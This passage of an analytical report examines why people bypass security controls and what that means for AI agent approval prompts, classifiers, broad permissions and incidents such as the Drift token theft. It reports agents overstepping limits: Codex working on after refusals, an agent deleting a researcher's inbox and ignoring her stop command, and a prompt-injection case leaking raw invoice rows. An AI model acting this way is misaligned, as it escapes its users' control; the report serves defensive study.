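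Other research has found similar results. *Comply or die is dead* examined the reasons 126 employees gave for breaking security policies and identified a perceived conflict with productive work as one. A 2013 University of Oxford seminar summary, *New Approaches To Managing Information Security Behaviour in Organisations*, draws on interviews with hundreds of employees and surveys of thousands, and gives lost productivity, or the fear of it, as the most common cause. Later interviews at a different organisation uncovered more shadow security practices. This agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem, though, because Sasse took part in the research on passwords, the compliance budget and shadow security.

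### Workarounds in hospitals

Koppel, Smith and colleagues (2015) found similar behaviour in hospitals, where a delay can harm a patient. For *Workarounds to Computer Access in Healthcare Organizations*, they interviewed and observed hundreds of medical workers, shadowed clinicians, and spoke to 19 security experts, IT managers and IT staff. They describe workarounds as the norm but give no rates, so their research is better evidence of how workarounds happen than of how common they are.

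Many of the examples involve logging out. At one hospital, computers ended a session when a sensor detected that the user had left, so clinicians put Styrofoam cups over the sensors. At another, the most junior member of a medical team had to keep pressing the space bar on everyone's keyboard to prevent timeouts. One physician's dictation system logged him out after five minutes, and logging back in took a minute. He estimated that he spent almost an hour and a half of a 14-hour day logging in.

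Access rules also had trouble keeping up with changes in people's jobs. Trainee doctors moved to a different service every 30 days, so administrators had to change their permissions each time. But a colleague might still ask a trainee about a former patient whose records the trainee could no longer open. An agent's work can change within minutes, leaving its permissions similarly out of date.

Computers can also remove the flexibility that people used to rely on. *Capability Exchange* (Qin, Freebairn and Smith, 2013) attributes some of clinicians' difficulties to strict computer systems that eliminated their informal ways of working. Koppel and colleagues describe a hospital where nurses moved patients to an operating room two minutes away and had to record the arrival time. On paper, they wrote down a time two minutes ahead before leaving. The new electronic system refused future times,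 so the nurses stayed logged in, turned off the monitor and came back afterwards to enter the time. This left the patient's record open on an unattended computer.

Some workarounds also created new dangers. Doctors ordered drugs for the wrong patient because somebody had left a computer logged in to another patient's record. One system wouldn't let clinicians finish a session with certain patients until they had ordered a blood thinner, even if the patient was already taking one. Clinicians got around this by ordering a second dose, logging out, and logging back in to cancel it. If they had forgotten to cancel, the second dose could have killed the patient.

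### Repeated warnings

Habituation is the weakening of a person's response to something that happens repeatedly without consequence. Someone may stop to read a security warning when it is new, but if she clicks through it several times and nothing bad happens, the click becomes routine. When a warning concerns a real attack, it looks like the others, and she may dismiss it before taking in what it says. Habituation can affect even someone who intends to read the warning, whereas the compliance budget describes people who decide not to make an effort.

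Herley cites research by Sunshine and colleagues which found that people learn to ignore certificate warnings when they see them repeatedly without a real threat. Several laboratory studies also found that most participants clicked through these warnings. Security specialists often took this as evidence that warnings were useless.

*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013), the largest field study in this body of research, challenged that conclusion. Akhawe and Felt recorded 25.4 million warnings that Chrome and Firefox users saw during ordinary browsing, and counted how often people continued to the website anyway.

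| Warning | Firefox users who continued | Chrome users who continued |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate problem | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Most people obeyed five of the six browser warnings. Earlier laboratory results were probably too pessimistic, partly because browsers had since redesigned their warnings and partly because being in a laboratory affected how participants behaved. In one of those experiments, 46 per cent of participants said they had clicked through because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task.

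The warnings also differed in how often they were right. Akhawe and Felt consider false alarms about malware and phishing sites negligibly rare, whereas many certificate warnings come from harmless website setup mistakes. People were more likely to obey the warnings that were nearly always correct, as one would expect from Herley's argument. Approval prompts for AI agents seem closer to certificate warnings, because they appear often and usually concern harmless actions.

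Akhawe and Felt did find signs of what they call warning fatigue. In Chrome, the most common certificate error made up 56 per cent of certificate warnings, and people clicked through it 81.8 per cent of the time. For expired certificates, which made up 17.6 per cent, the rate was 57.4 per cent. People clicked through about half of the warnings for the most common error within 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for expired certificates.

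This fits habituation but doesn't prove it. The study didn't track whether individuals read less carefully after seeing more warnings, and the errors differed in other ways. For example, an expired certificate often appears on a site that worked the week before, so the warning may get attention because it is surprising.

Chrome also repeated the certificate warning on every visit, while Firefox by default remembered an exception. Akhawe and Felt give the example of someone who leaves one site after a warning and visits another nine times despite a warning. Firefox would show her two warnings and record a click-through rate of 50 per cent, while Chrome would show ten and record 90 per cent, even though she made the same decisions about both sites. Part of the gap between the browsers' click-through rates may therefore reflect how often each one shows the warning.

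Requiring more clicks to get past a browser warning didn't seem to deter people much. Firefox's certificate warning required three clicks, but about 85 per cent of people who reached the last step completed it. Chrome's malware and phishing warnings required two clicks and Firefox's only one, yet Chrome users continued more often. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people decide once, when they see the warning, and then click as many times as they need to.

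Technical skill may not help either. Linux users, whom Akhawe and Felt treat as probably more skilled, clicked through 34.8 per cent of Firefox's phishing warnings, compared with 8.9 per cent for Windows users. The pattern was reversed for Chrome's malware warnings, so it isn't a general rule, but it is a reason to doubt that developers will be especially careful with their coding agents' prompts.

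### Four kinds of bypass

Workarounds differ in what protection they remove and in what an investigator can find out afterwards. The table below separates four kinds.

| Bypass | Example | Protection lost | Record left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving without reading | Dismissing a certificate warning within two seconds | A person's judgement of one action | An approval in the user's name |
| Making a standing exception | Telling Firefox to remember an exception | Later checks on everything the exception covers | The exception, but no decision on each later action |
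| Switching the control off | Putting a cup over a logout sensor | Everything that control did | Perhaps a changed setting, and only what other systems log |
| Moving to an unapproved tool | Copying work files to a personal memory stick | All the controls on the approved route | Possibly nothing the organisation can see |

When a worker approves an agent's request without reading it, other defences such as a sandbox stay in place, unless the request was to leave the sandbox. However, the log records the approval but not whether the worker understood the action, so an investigator may conclude that someone reviewed the request when no one did.

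A standing exception saves the worker from answering the same question again, and may be sensible if it is narrow. But circumstances can change while the exception remains. Suppose a developer tells an agent that it may always run the project's tests. If the agent later edits a test so that the test deletes files, the agent can run it without asking her again, even though the command was harmless when she approved it.

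When people switch off a control because it interferes with one action, they also remove it for dangerous actions, and they may forget to switch it back on. However, an administrator can look for the changed setting, and a separate system may still log what the agent does.

Moving the work elsewhere is harder to detect. If a company restricts its approved assistant too tightly, a worker might paste a customer list into an assistant on her personal account. The company's logs would show little or nothing, and its administrators couldn't revoke the other assistant's access because they wouldn't know about it. The shadow agents that Surapani and colleagues describe cause the same problem.

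Some workarounds don't fit into one kind. An employee who borrows a login leaves the access control switched on and stays on the official system, but the system checks and logs the wrong person. The table also doesn't rank the kinds by danger, since carelessly approving one irreversible deletion could do more damage than running an agent without controls for a week on a practice project.

### Can a stricter control be less safe?

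Whether stricter controls backfire depends on how often people bypass them and what happens when they do. Suppose an agent's work would cause one unit of harm over some period without any control. A strict control stops a share *s* of that harm when people leave it on, and a lenient control stops a smaller share *l*. People bypass the strict control with probability *b*, and a bypass multiplies the original one unit of harm by *k*. For now, assume nobody bypasses the lenient control.

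The expected harm under the strict control has two parts. With probability 1 − *b* the control is working and lets through 1 − *s*, and with probability *b* the harm is *k*. The total is

(1 − *b*)(1 − *s*) + *bk*.

The harm under the lenient control is 1 − *l*. The strict control is therefore worse when

(1 − *b*)(1 − *s*) + *bk* > 1 − *l*.

Rearranging gives

*b* > (*s* − *l*) / (*k* − 1 + *s*),

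as long as *k* is greater than 1 − *s*, meaning that a bypass leads to more harm than the working control would let through.

Suppose the strict control stops 99 per cent of harm and the lenient one stops 90 per cent. If a bypass only removes the protection, *k* = 1, and the strict control does worse than the lenient one when people bypass it more than 9.1 per cent of the time. If a bypass doubles the unprotected harm, *k* = 2, and the threshold falls to 4.5 per cent. The next table uses the same invented inputs and sets the harm with no control at 1,000 units.

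| Bypass rate of the strict control | Strict control, *k* = 1 | Strict control, *k* = 2 | Lenient control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| 2% | 30 | 50 | 100 |
| 5% | 60 | 110 | 100 |
| 10% | 109 | 209 | 100 |
| 20% | 208 | 408 | 100 |

The threshold is low because the strict control has little room to improve on the lenient one. It prevents an extra 90 units when it works, but with *k* = 1, a complete bypass adds 990 units. One complete bypass therefore cancels the benefit of eleven comparable periods in which the control stays on.

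A bypass can make *k* greater than 1 by adding a new danger, as when the hospital systems led clinicians to order a second dose or leave a patient's record open. With an agent, a worker who switches to a personal assistant may give it data that would otherwise have stayed on the company's systems. People may also take more risks if they think a control is still protecting them.

But *k* can be less than 1 if people protect themselves in some other way, as many did in the research on shadow security. If their precautions halve the unprotected harm, the threshold in the example rises to 18.4 per cent. If their precautions stop at least 90 per cent of that harm, they are at least as good as the lenient control, so the strict control can't be worse however often people bypass it.

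We don't have good measurements of *b*. Of the people Kirlappos and colleagues interviewed, 13 employees (11 per cent) mentioned borrowed logins, but that figure doesn't measure what share of the harm occurred while somebody was bypassing a control. Browser malware warnings offer a closer comparison because nearly all of them are correct. People clicked through 7.2 per cent of these warnings in Firefox, which is below the 9.1 per cent threshold, and 23.2 per cent in Chrome, which is above it. Bypass rates could therefore plausibly be high enough to matter. This doesn't show that either browser would be safer with weaker warnings, since the values of *s* and *l* are invented and some people who clicked through may have come to no harm.

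### When the argument fails

The calculation treats bypasses as equally likely for safe and dangerous work, but people may choose when to bypass a control. Suppose workers bypass it for 30 per cent of their tasks, but only for routine ones that account for 2 per cent of the potential harm. The relevant value of *b* is then 2 per cent. With *k* = 1, the strict control leads to 30 units of harm and the lenient one to 100, so the strict control is still much safer.

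The opposite can also happen, because dangerous tasks often need broad access and so may be the ones a strict control disrupts most. If people bypass the strict control for only 2 per cent of tasks, but those tasks account for 30 per cent of the potential harm, it leads to 307 units of harm. An administrator who looked only at how many tasks ran without the control would reach the wrong conclusion in both cases.

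People also bypass lenient controls. If they do so with probability *a*, and the effect of a bypass is the same, the strict control is worse only when

*b* > [(*s* − *l*) + *a*(*k* − 1 + *l*)] / (*k* − 1 + *s*).

With *a* at 5 per cent, the threshold in the example rises from 9.1 to 13.6 per cent for *k* = 1, and from 4.5 to 9.3 per cent for *k* = 2. If people bypass both controls equally often, the strict one is safer unless they bypass both all the time. The argument therefore needs evidence that strictness itself causes more bypasses. A high bypass rate on a strict control isn't enough to show this, because some people may switch off any control.

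If nobody can bypass the strict control, *b* is zero and the argument fails. Browsers prevent bypasses for some websites. About 20 per cent of the certificate warnings that Akhawe and Felt recorded in Chrome gave users no way to continue, partly because the browser had stricter rules for sites such as Google, PayPal and Twitter. Similarly, an administrator can remove the setting that lets an agent run without a sandbox.

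People may still be able to avoid a control that they can't switch off. Someone who can't get past a warning in Chrome can open the page in another browser, and a worker who can't change the company's agent can use a different one. Kirlappos and colleagues think hard technical controls may prevent shadow security, but warn that they also cause resentment and make people more resistant to rules from the security department.

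The calculation also leaves out the work that a strict control prevents. Koppel and colleagues found emergency supply rooms where staff had written the lock code on the door so that clinicians who forgot it could still get supplies. A lock with no workaround would protect the supplies better, but a patient might have to wait while someone looked for the code.

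## What happens to approval prompts in daily use

Until August 2026, new Claude Code sessions started by default in what Anthropic now calls manual mode. At each approval prompt, the user could approve that one action or allow it from then on. New sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans now start in auto mode, where a second model, called a classifier, reviews actions in the user's place. To justify the change, Anthropic published figures on how people had been answering the prompts.

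### What a correct answer requires

To answer a prompt correctly, the user has to read the command and know what it does and what it will affect. Anthropic gives `find . -name "*.tmp" -exec rm {} \;` as an example of a command that an office worker shouldn't have to judge. It deletes every file ending in `.tmp` in the current folder and its subfolders. Most developers could work that out, but they would also need to know which folder is current and whether anything still uses those files.

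A single character can determine whether a command is safe to approve. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files. In one, an agent tried to delete a file named `~`. The command line treats an unescaped `~` as the user's home directory, so the agent deleted that instead. To catch the mistake, a reviewer would have had to notice a missing backslash or quotation mark.

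Even an expert can't always spot the danger from an approval prompt, because it may be in code that the command runs. For example, `cargo build` compiles a project written in the Rust language. If the project depends on a malicious package, that package's build script can read the user's login key and change her command-line settings, but the prompt shows only `cargo build`. Uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of the 290 reports.

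The user may also need to know what the agent did earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent told to send an outside auditor only summary totals. A planted instruction leads it to copy the raw invoice rows into `report.csv`, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are allowed and the file name looks ordinary, so the user has no reason to refuse without knowing how the agent made the file.

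*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of approval designs, reports that most approval prompts in commercial agents show a raw command on a single line. Products use more informative displays, such as a comparison of a file before and after a change, for file edits but not for commands.

### Why a high approval rate proves little

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) also gives the 93 per cent approval rate mentioned earlier. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the rate at 97 per cent. Auto mode was available by then, so the people still answering prompts may have been a different group, and the rise doesn't necessarily mean that people became less careful.

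Neither figure proves that reviewers were inattentive, because most prompts concern harmless actions. If 3 per cent of requests deserve refusal, a perfect reviewer would approve 97 per cent. So would someone who refused 3 per cent at random, but they would let through nearly all the bad requests.

In general, if a share *d* of requests is dangerous, and the user refuses a share *h* of those and a share *f* of the harmless ones, the approval rate is

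1 − *dh* − (1 − *d*)*f*.

When *d* is small, *h* hardly affects the result. If one request in a thousand is dangerous, catching every dangerous request instead of none changes the result by a tenth of a percentage point.

Anthropic contrasts the prompts with plans, in which Claude describes how it intends to do a task before starting. Users reject 39 per cent of plans, so people evidently do read some of what an agent shows them. But a developer may reject a plan because she prefers a different approach, which doesn't show that she would recognise a dangerous command in it.

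### One dangerous command in each session

To measure how well people review permission prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command to create a case with a known right answer. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm.

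The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 per cent. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. The classifier alone stopped 800, the testers alone stopped 6, both stopped 137, and neither stopped 110.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
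| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the two checks would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. The testers refused about 15 per cent of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5 per cent of those it missed.

Testers also refused fewer dangerous commands later in a session, about 17 per cent early on and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The drop is consistent with habituation. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have clicked through them faster from the start.

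With this many testers, chance alone would probably move the 13.6 per cent by only about two percentage points. A bigger concern is that the testers may not have behaved as developers do at work. The code belonged to a test environment, so they had little to lose by approving a command that might wreck it. As in the earlier browser-warning experiment, some may have felt safe or wanted to finish. Developers are probably more careful with their own systems, but the testers knew that somebody was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual.

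Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it sells the product that did better and announced the figures in a post promoting it. The post doesn't list the dangerous commands. A command swapped in from outside probably had little to do with the tester's task, so a classifier that compares actions with the user's request would catch it more easily.

The classifier did slightly worse on real cases. In March, Anthropic tested it on 52 dangerous actions that Claude had attempted while trying to help the company's employees, and it missed 17 per cent. Some of those actions were in the sample because an employee had refused them, so people do catch dangerous requests in their own work. Anthropic wrote that replacing manual review with the classifier is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully.

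These objections make the exact size of the gap uncertain, but their effect would have to be very large to close it. Even if developers at work were four times as likely as the testers to refuse dangerous commands, they would still approve almost half of them.

Anthropic found a smaller difference in real use. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Users had chosen their own mode and may have used each for different work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't show how often either mode leads to harm overall.

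### Independent experiments

Hossain and colleagues divided 80 volunteers among four versions of an approval prompt and gave each person 12 requests, half of them malicious. People who saw a conventional prompt, with a short description of the action, approved 55.0 per cent of the unsafe requests and 91.7 per cent of the legitimate ones. Adding the exact details of the action reduced unsafe approvals to 43.3 per cent. Adding the user's original instructions and a full history of the agent's actions reduced them to 32.5 per cent.

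The fourth version gave the same facts as the full history but also stated their combined consequence, for example that the attachment contained raw invoice rows. This version had the lowest rate of unsafe approvals, 24.2 per cent, but with 20 people in each group, the difference from the full history could be due to chance.

People took longer to decide when the prompt gave them more information. The median decision took 16.3 seconds with the conventional prompt, 33.2 with the consequence statement and 38.6 with the full history. At 100 prompts a day, that is roughly 27, 55 and 64 minutes. People who saw the consequence statement also approved a slightly smaller share of legitimate requests, 85.8 per cent.

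People without software training did fairly well at judging approval requests written in plain language. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 34 such people approved or refused each of an assistant's 18 actions during a simulated day. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task. Participants blocked 59.6 per cent of these and allowed 94.1 per cent of the actions the task required.

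| Study and prompt | Bad requests shown | Share refused |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Code prompt | One per session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
| Hossain and colleagues, consequence statement | 6 of 12 | 75.8% |
| Yan, plain description | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |

The studies used different tasks and different definitions of a bad request, so the table can't show how much each design helps. Some of Yan's seven actions were also fairly harmless. Only 12 per cent of participants refused to let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, but 79 per cent refused to let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. Refusals probably reflect what people wanted as well as how carefully they read.

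People may also check requests more carefully when bad ones are common. Bad requests are probably much rarer in daily work than in either independent experiment, so Anthropic's test was more realistic in that respect. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main risk when violations are rare.

Yan also let 35 other participants set rules before the simulated day began. For each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, they could choose "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. When those rules later produced prompts about actions outside the requested task, participants approved 133 of 199.

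### What developers say they do

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners who between them used Claude Code, GitHub Copilot, Codex, Gemini CLI and Cursor. They then surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7 per cent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 per cent skimmed them and 20.6 per cent approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

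People tend to overstate how careful they are, so the real share of careful readers may be lower. In a much smaller study, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 users of AI agents said they read prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" simply to dismiss them.

Many developers try to save their attention for risky requests. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6 per cent said they looked more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6 per cent said they did so when a request was unexpected. This is a sensible use of limited time, but it depends on recognising risk at a glance. Someone who reads only the requests that look dangerous would miss a malicious package that runs during `cargo build`.

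One interviewee said that having to click on an approval prompt every ten seconds defeated the point of using an agent to work faster. Another found it exhausting to read each request and decide whether to approve it.

Refusing a request may not keep an agent within the user's limits. One interviewee refused several of Codex's requests while debugging. Codex eventually stopped asking but kept working, and he couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the limits he had tried to set. Salerno and colleagues recommend that products let users reject a whole approach as well as a single action.

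### How users remove the prompts

Approval rates cover only the prompts people see, and many users have set their tools to show fewer. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands to run without a prompt. That share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

Most of these rules were very broad. Five per cent of users allowed any shell command, and another 43 per cent had rules such as `python:*`. Python runs whatever program it receives, so that rule permits almost anything the user's account can do. If both percentages refer to all active users, as the wording suggests, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote one broad enough to allow arbitrary code.

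A user can grant an agent broad permission while approving a small request. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, a user asked Codex to replace one word in a file. The approval prompt showed a long shell command and offered the option "Yes, and don't ask again for sed -i". `sed -i` edits files in place, so a user who chose that option to save time would also approve later edits without seeing them.

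Users can also switch prompts off completely. Anthropic reports that 62 per cent of users had used the mode that bypasses permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, including people who did so only once, perhaps for something harmless. More seriously, 25 per cent of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. Some of those sessions may have run in a sandbox or on a disposable machine, where turning off prompts can be reasonable. Three of the people Salerno and colleagues interviewed said they paid less attention to permissions when working in a controlled environment.

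A quarter of sessions is well above 9.1 per cent, the point at which the strict control in the earlier example became worse than the lenient one, although those sessions may not account for a quarter of the harm. More importantly, the example assumed that the strict control works whenever people leave it on. If users catch only 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands, as Anthropic's testers did, manual approval does worse than the classifier even if nobody turns it off.

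Outside evidence also suggests that broad permissions are common. In *1 in 5 Developers Grant AI Vibe Coding Tools Unrestricted Workstation Access* (2026), the security company UpGuard analyzed 18,470 Claude Code settings files that developers had posted on GitHub and claims that a fifth of developers let agents take high-risk actions without oversight. But people who publish their settings may be less cautious than others, one developer can have several files, and UpGuard has a commercial interest in security risks.

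Agents other than Claude Code have the same problem. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 reports covering 13 agents, including Codex, Cursor, Gemini and Copilot. Automatic approval contributed to 80 of the reports, and Zhong and colleagues attribute its use to the hundreds of prompts a session can produce. Because the collection contains only reported problems, it can't show how many users turn prompts off or how often that leads to harm.

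### Experienced users approve more and interrupt more

High approval rates may partly reflect users supervising agents by interrupting them rather than by approving each action. Anthropic found that experienced Claude Code users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupt the agent more often while it works. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users approve everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions. According to jc-aiwiki's second-hand summary of the same research, this share rises to more than 40 per cent for users with at least 750 sessions, and the interruption rate rises from 5 to about 9 per cent.

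On this reading, experienced users still pay attention, but they follow the work as a whole and step in when it goes wrong. That may be a better use of their time than judging every command. The survey by Salerno and colleagues offers some support, since 69.2 per cent of respondents said they interrupted, redirected or stopped agents when necessary.

But more interruptions don't necessarily mean better supervision. Users who have turned prompts off can't stop the agent by refusing one, so they have to interrupt it instead. Experienced users may also give agents harder tasks that need more correction. In addition, 40.2 per cent of the respondents said they let agents run with little active monitoring.

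Anthropic considers this kind of supervision fallible too, because the user has to be technical and attentive enough to notice when the agent goes off course. Noticing gets harder as agents write more complicated commands and people run several at once.

An interruption can also come too late, since a deletion or an upload may take only a moment. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox without confirming, and kept going when she told it to stop.

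## How broad access accumulates and what it has cost

When nobody stops an agent in time, the damage depends on how much access it has. That access often grows through small decisions that each save somebody time.

### How a pilot ends up with broad access

Suppose the finance team wants to try the invoice assistant for two weeks. The team would have to ask the IT department for a separate account, so it connects the assistant through the finance manager's login instead. This also lets the assistant open payroll records and approve payments. The trial goes well and the team keeps using the assistant. Moving it to its own account would require working out what access it needs and perhaps interrupting the monthly accounts, so nobody does it.

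Narrow access takes longer to set up, even when a team starts with a new account. If a job needs twelve permissions and the administrator thinks of nine, the assistant may fail three times. Each time, somebody has to identify the missing permission, request it and run the job again. An administrator role would have avoided all three failures.

An agent can also become over-privileged when every grant is correct at the time. If *N*ᵢ is the set of permissions that task *i* needs and nobody withdraws any, then after *n* tasks the agent holds

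*A*ₙ = *N*₁ ∪ *N*₂ ∪ … ∪ *N*ₙ.

Suppose each task needs five permissions, each task after the first needs two that the agent doesn't have yet, and none are revoked. After 20 tasks the agent holds 5 + 19 × 2 = 43 permissions, and its current task uses about 12 per cent of them. A reviewer who checked each grant separately would have found nothing wrong. Connecting new tools has the same effect, because each tool adds its own scopes and the old ones stay in place.

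People have little incentive to withdraw access. Removing a permission that something still needs stops work and makes colleagues complain, while removing an unneeded one has no visible benefit. Parkinson and colleagues cite research that found excess authority persists because the people and programs that hold it never use most of it. An unused permission causes no errors, so nobody notices it.

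An organisation could automatically withdraw any permission that an agent hasn't used for 90 days. This would remove much of the excess, but also the permissions the agent needs only to prepare the annual accounts. Somebody would then have to restore them at a busy time, and might ask for an exemption from the rule.

### What the figures on unused permissions measure

Over-privilege seems to be normal in ordinary computing. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's analysis of several cloud platforms, in which identities (accounts belonging to people or programs) used only 1 per cent of their permissions. They also cite a finding that 99.8 per cent of 447,000 GitHub workflows (scripts that run automatically, for example to test new code) were over-privileged.

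The 1 per cent figure doesn't mean organisations could safely remove the other 99 per cent, because some permissions are for rare events such as restoring a backup. The figure also depends on how finely a platform divides its permissions. An administrator who uses 50 of the 5,000 operations covered by a role is using 1 per cent of them, even though somebody granted only one broad role. A vendor may also have a commercial interest in showing that companies have a permissions problem.

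In other ways, the figure could understate the problem. It counts a permission as used even if the holder could have managed without it, as with the command line in the PRISM experiment. It also doesn't reflect how long people and programs hold permissions between uses. Suppose an agent needs payment access for ten minutes a week but holds it all the time. The permission counts as used, but the agent needs it for only about 0.1 per cent of the week, and an attacker could exploit it during the rest.

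The workflow figure is so close to 100 per cent that it probably reflects a common default rather than hundreds of thousands of separate decisions to grant too much access. It also doesn't measure how much excess access each workflow had. If a single unnecessary permission counts as over-privilege, a workflow that can needlessly edit comments counts the same as one that can needlessly rewrite the project's code.

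Neither figure is specifically about AI agents. The closest measurement is Anthropic's 2026 finding that nearly half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written very broad standing rules. This is better evidence than a survey because it records what users did, but it doesn't show how much of the access they allowed was access the agents needed.

Unused permissions may also be more dangerous when an agent holds them. An employee with access to a system she never uses will probably leave it alone. An agent that can't finish a task may look for another way to do it and find a permission that everyone had forgotten.

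### Agents that nobody approved

Slow approval can lead staff to use agents that their organisation doesn't know about. Suppose a company takes six weeks to review an AI tool that would save an employee two hours a week. She would lose twelve hours by waiting, but she can sign in with a personal account in a few minutes. If something goes wrong, the company bears most of the harm. Employees in the shadow security research borrowed colleagues' logins for similar reasons.

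OpenClaw, an open-source agent that became popular in early 2026, is the best-known agent that people can install themselves. It runs on the user's computer and takes instructions through ordinary chat apps, so an employee can start using it without asking her company to buy or install anything.

Suppose an employee connects an agent to her work mailbox and lets it run commands on her laptop. The agent can now read confidential messages, receive text from strangers and send messages out, the combination Meta's Rule of Two forbids. It may also find passwords or keys in files on the laptop. Once the company discovers the problem, it can disable her account, but it can't delete messages the agent has already copied to a personal computer or another service.

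OpenClaw is less dangerous on a spare computer with a new email account, where it can damage very little. It becomes dangerous when someone connects it to accounts and files that matter, but that access also makes it useful at work. If a company blocks OpenClaw but keeps the six-week review, the employee still has a reason to try another agent.

It is hard to measure how many employees do this. Download counts include hobbyists who never connect a work account, and people may not admit in a survey that they have broken a rule. Organisations can look for agents in their network traffic, but the Netskope-funded survey of US federal agencies suggests that many can't see that traffic clearly. A company that has found no unapproved agents may simply be unable to detect them.

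### Four incidents compared

The table below compares four incidents in which an AI product had access to something valuable. A person turned off a check in only one of them. The accounts come mostly from victims and suppliers, who may have reason to emphasise each other's mistakes.

| Incident | Access | Existing control | Known bypass before the loss | What was lost | What could have prevented or limited it |
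|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift, August 2025 | Customer records at hundreds of companies | Access tokens, often usable from anywhere | None | Copies of customer data and some credentials | Accepting tokens only from known network addresses |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | A whole hosting account | Written rules, and delayed deletion in the dashboard only | None reported | A live database, later recovered | Delayed deletion for every route |
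| Antigravity, November 2025 | A whole disk drive | Approval before commands run | Turbo mode | The drive's contents, mostly backed up elsewhere | A sandbox around the project folder |
| Replit, July 2025 | A live database | A written instruction to change nothing | None | About 2,400 records, later recovered | A separate database for development |

### Drift: stolen tokens and one control that worked

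Drift is an AI chat agent made by the sales-software company Salesloft. Companies put it on their websites to talk to visitors, and many connected it to Salesforce, where they kept their customer records. Drift held an OAuth token for each connection, so it had standing access to many companies' data.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft* reports that, according to the company, attackers got into Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025, then reached Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens from there. The attackers could use the chat agent's credentials directly, so they didn't need to trick its language model.

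Google's *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the attackers exported large amounts of data from many companies between about 8 and 18 August, then searched it for passwords and keys to other systems. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's active tokens. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) reports that the attack affected more than 700 organisations.

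Cloudflare (2025), one of the victims, published a timeline of the attack. The attacker first logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account on 12 August and, over the next few days, counted records and checked how much data a program could request from the service. On 17 August, the attacker copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the export job to hide the evidence. Cloudflare didn't hear about the problem until 23 August.

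The stolen text contained 104 Cloudflare API tokens. Customers sometimes paste keys or logs into support requests, so permission to read the requests also gave the attacker credentials for other systems. An administrator who classed Drift's access as "read-only" could have badly underestimated the damage an attacker could do with it. Cloudflare replaced all 104 tokens and found no sign of misuse.

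Drift appears to have been over-privileged. Cloudflare used the chatbot to let website visitors contact the company. A chatbot might need to open a support case or find a customer's record, but it is hard to see why it would need to export every case at once. Cloudflare now advises companies to audit outside applications and limit each one to the access it needs.

The excess access was even clearer at Zscaler, a security company that no longer needed its Drift token by August. According to CyberScoop's *Security leaders at Okta and Zscaler share lessons from Salesloft Drift attacks*, Zscaler stopped using Drift in July for unrelated reasons but left the token active. It planned to retire the token by the end of August, after making sure that nothing still depended on it. That caution is understandable, but the attackers used the token in the meantime.

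Okta, which sells identity software, also used Drift, and the attackers tried a stolen token against its Salesforce account. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) says the attempt failed because Okta had told Salesforce to accept connections only from approved network addresses. This is unusually good evidence that a control works, because the same attackers used the same method against companies with and without it. The restriction may protect less well against other attackers. Okta's chief security officer told CyberScoop that these attackers seemed to be running an automated script and weren't persistent. They had also got into Drift's cloud environment, so a more determined attacker might have sent requests from an address that Okta trusted.

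Okta also recommends proof of possession, which would have stopped someone who had only the token. It would have helped less if Drift had stored the private keys with the tokens and the attackers had copied both.

The Drift attack worked without anyone having to bypass a control. Many companies hadn't restricted network addresses, partly because doing so takes a lot of effort, and this left them as exposed as if they had bypassed the restriction. Each supplier has to provide the addresses it uses, and testing them can take days or weeks. Okta also had to route all its employees through a private network, and it says many online services don't offer the restriction at all.

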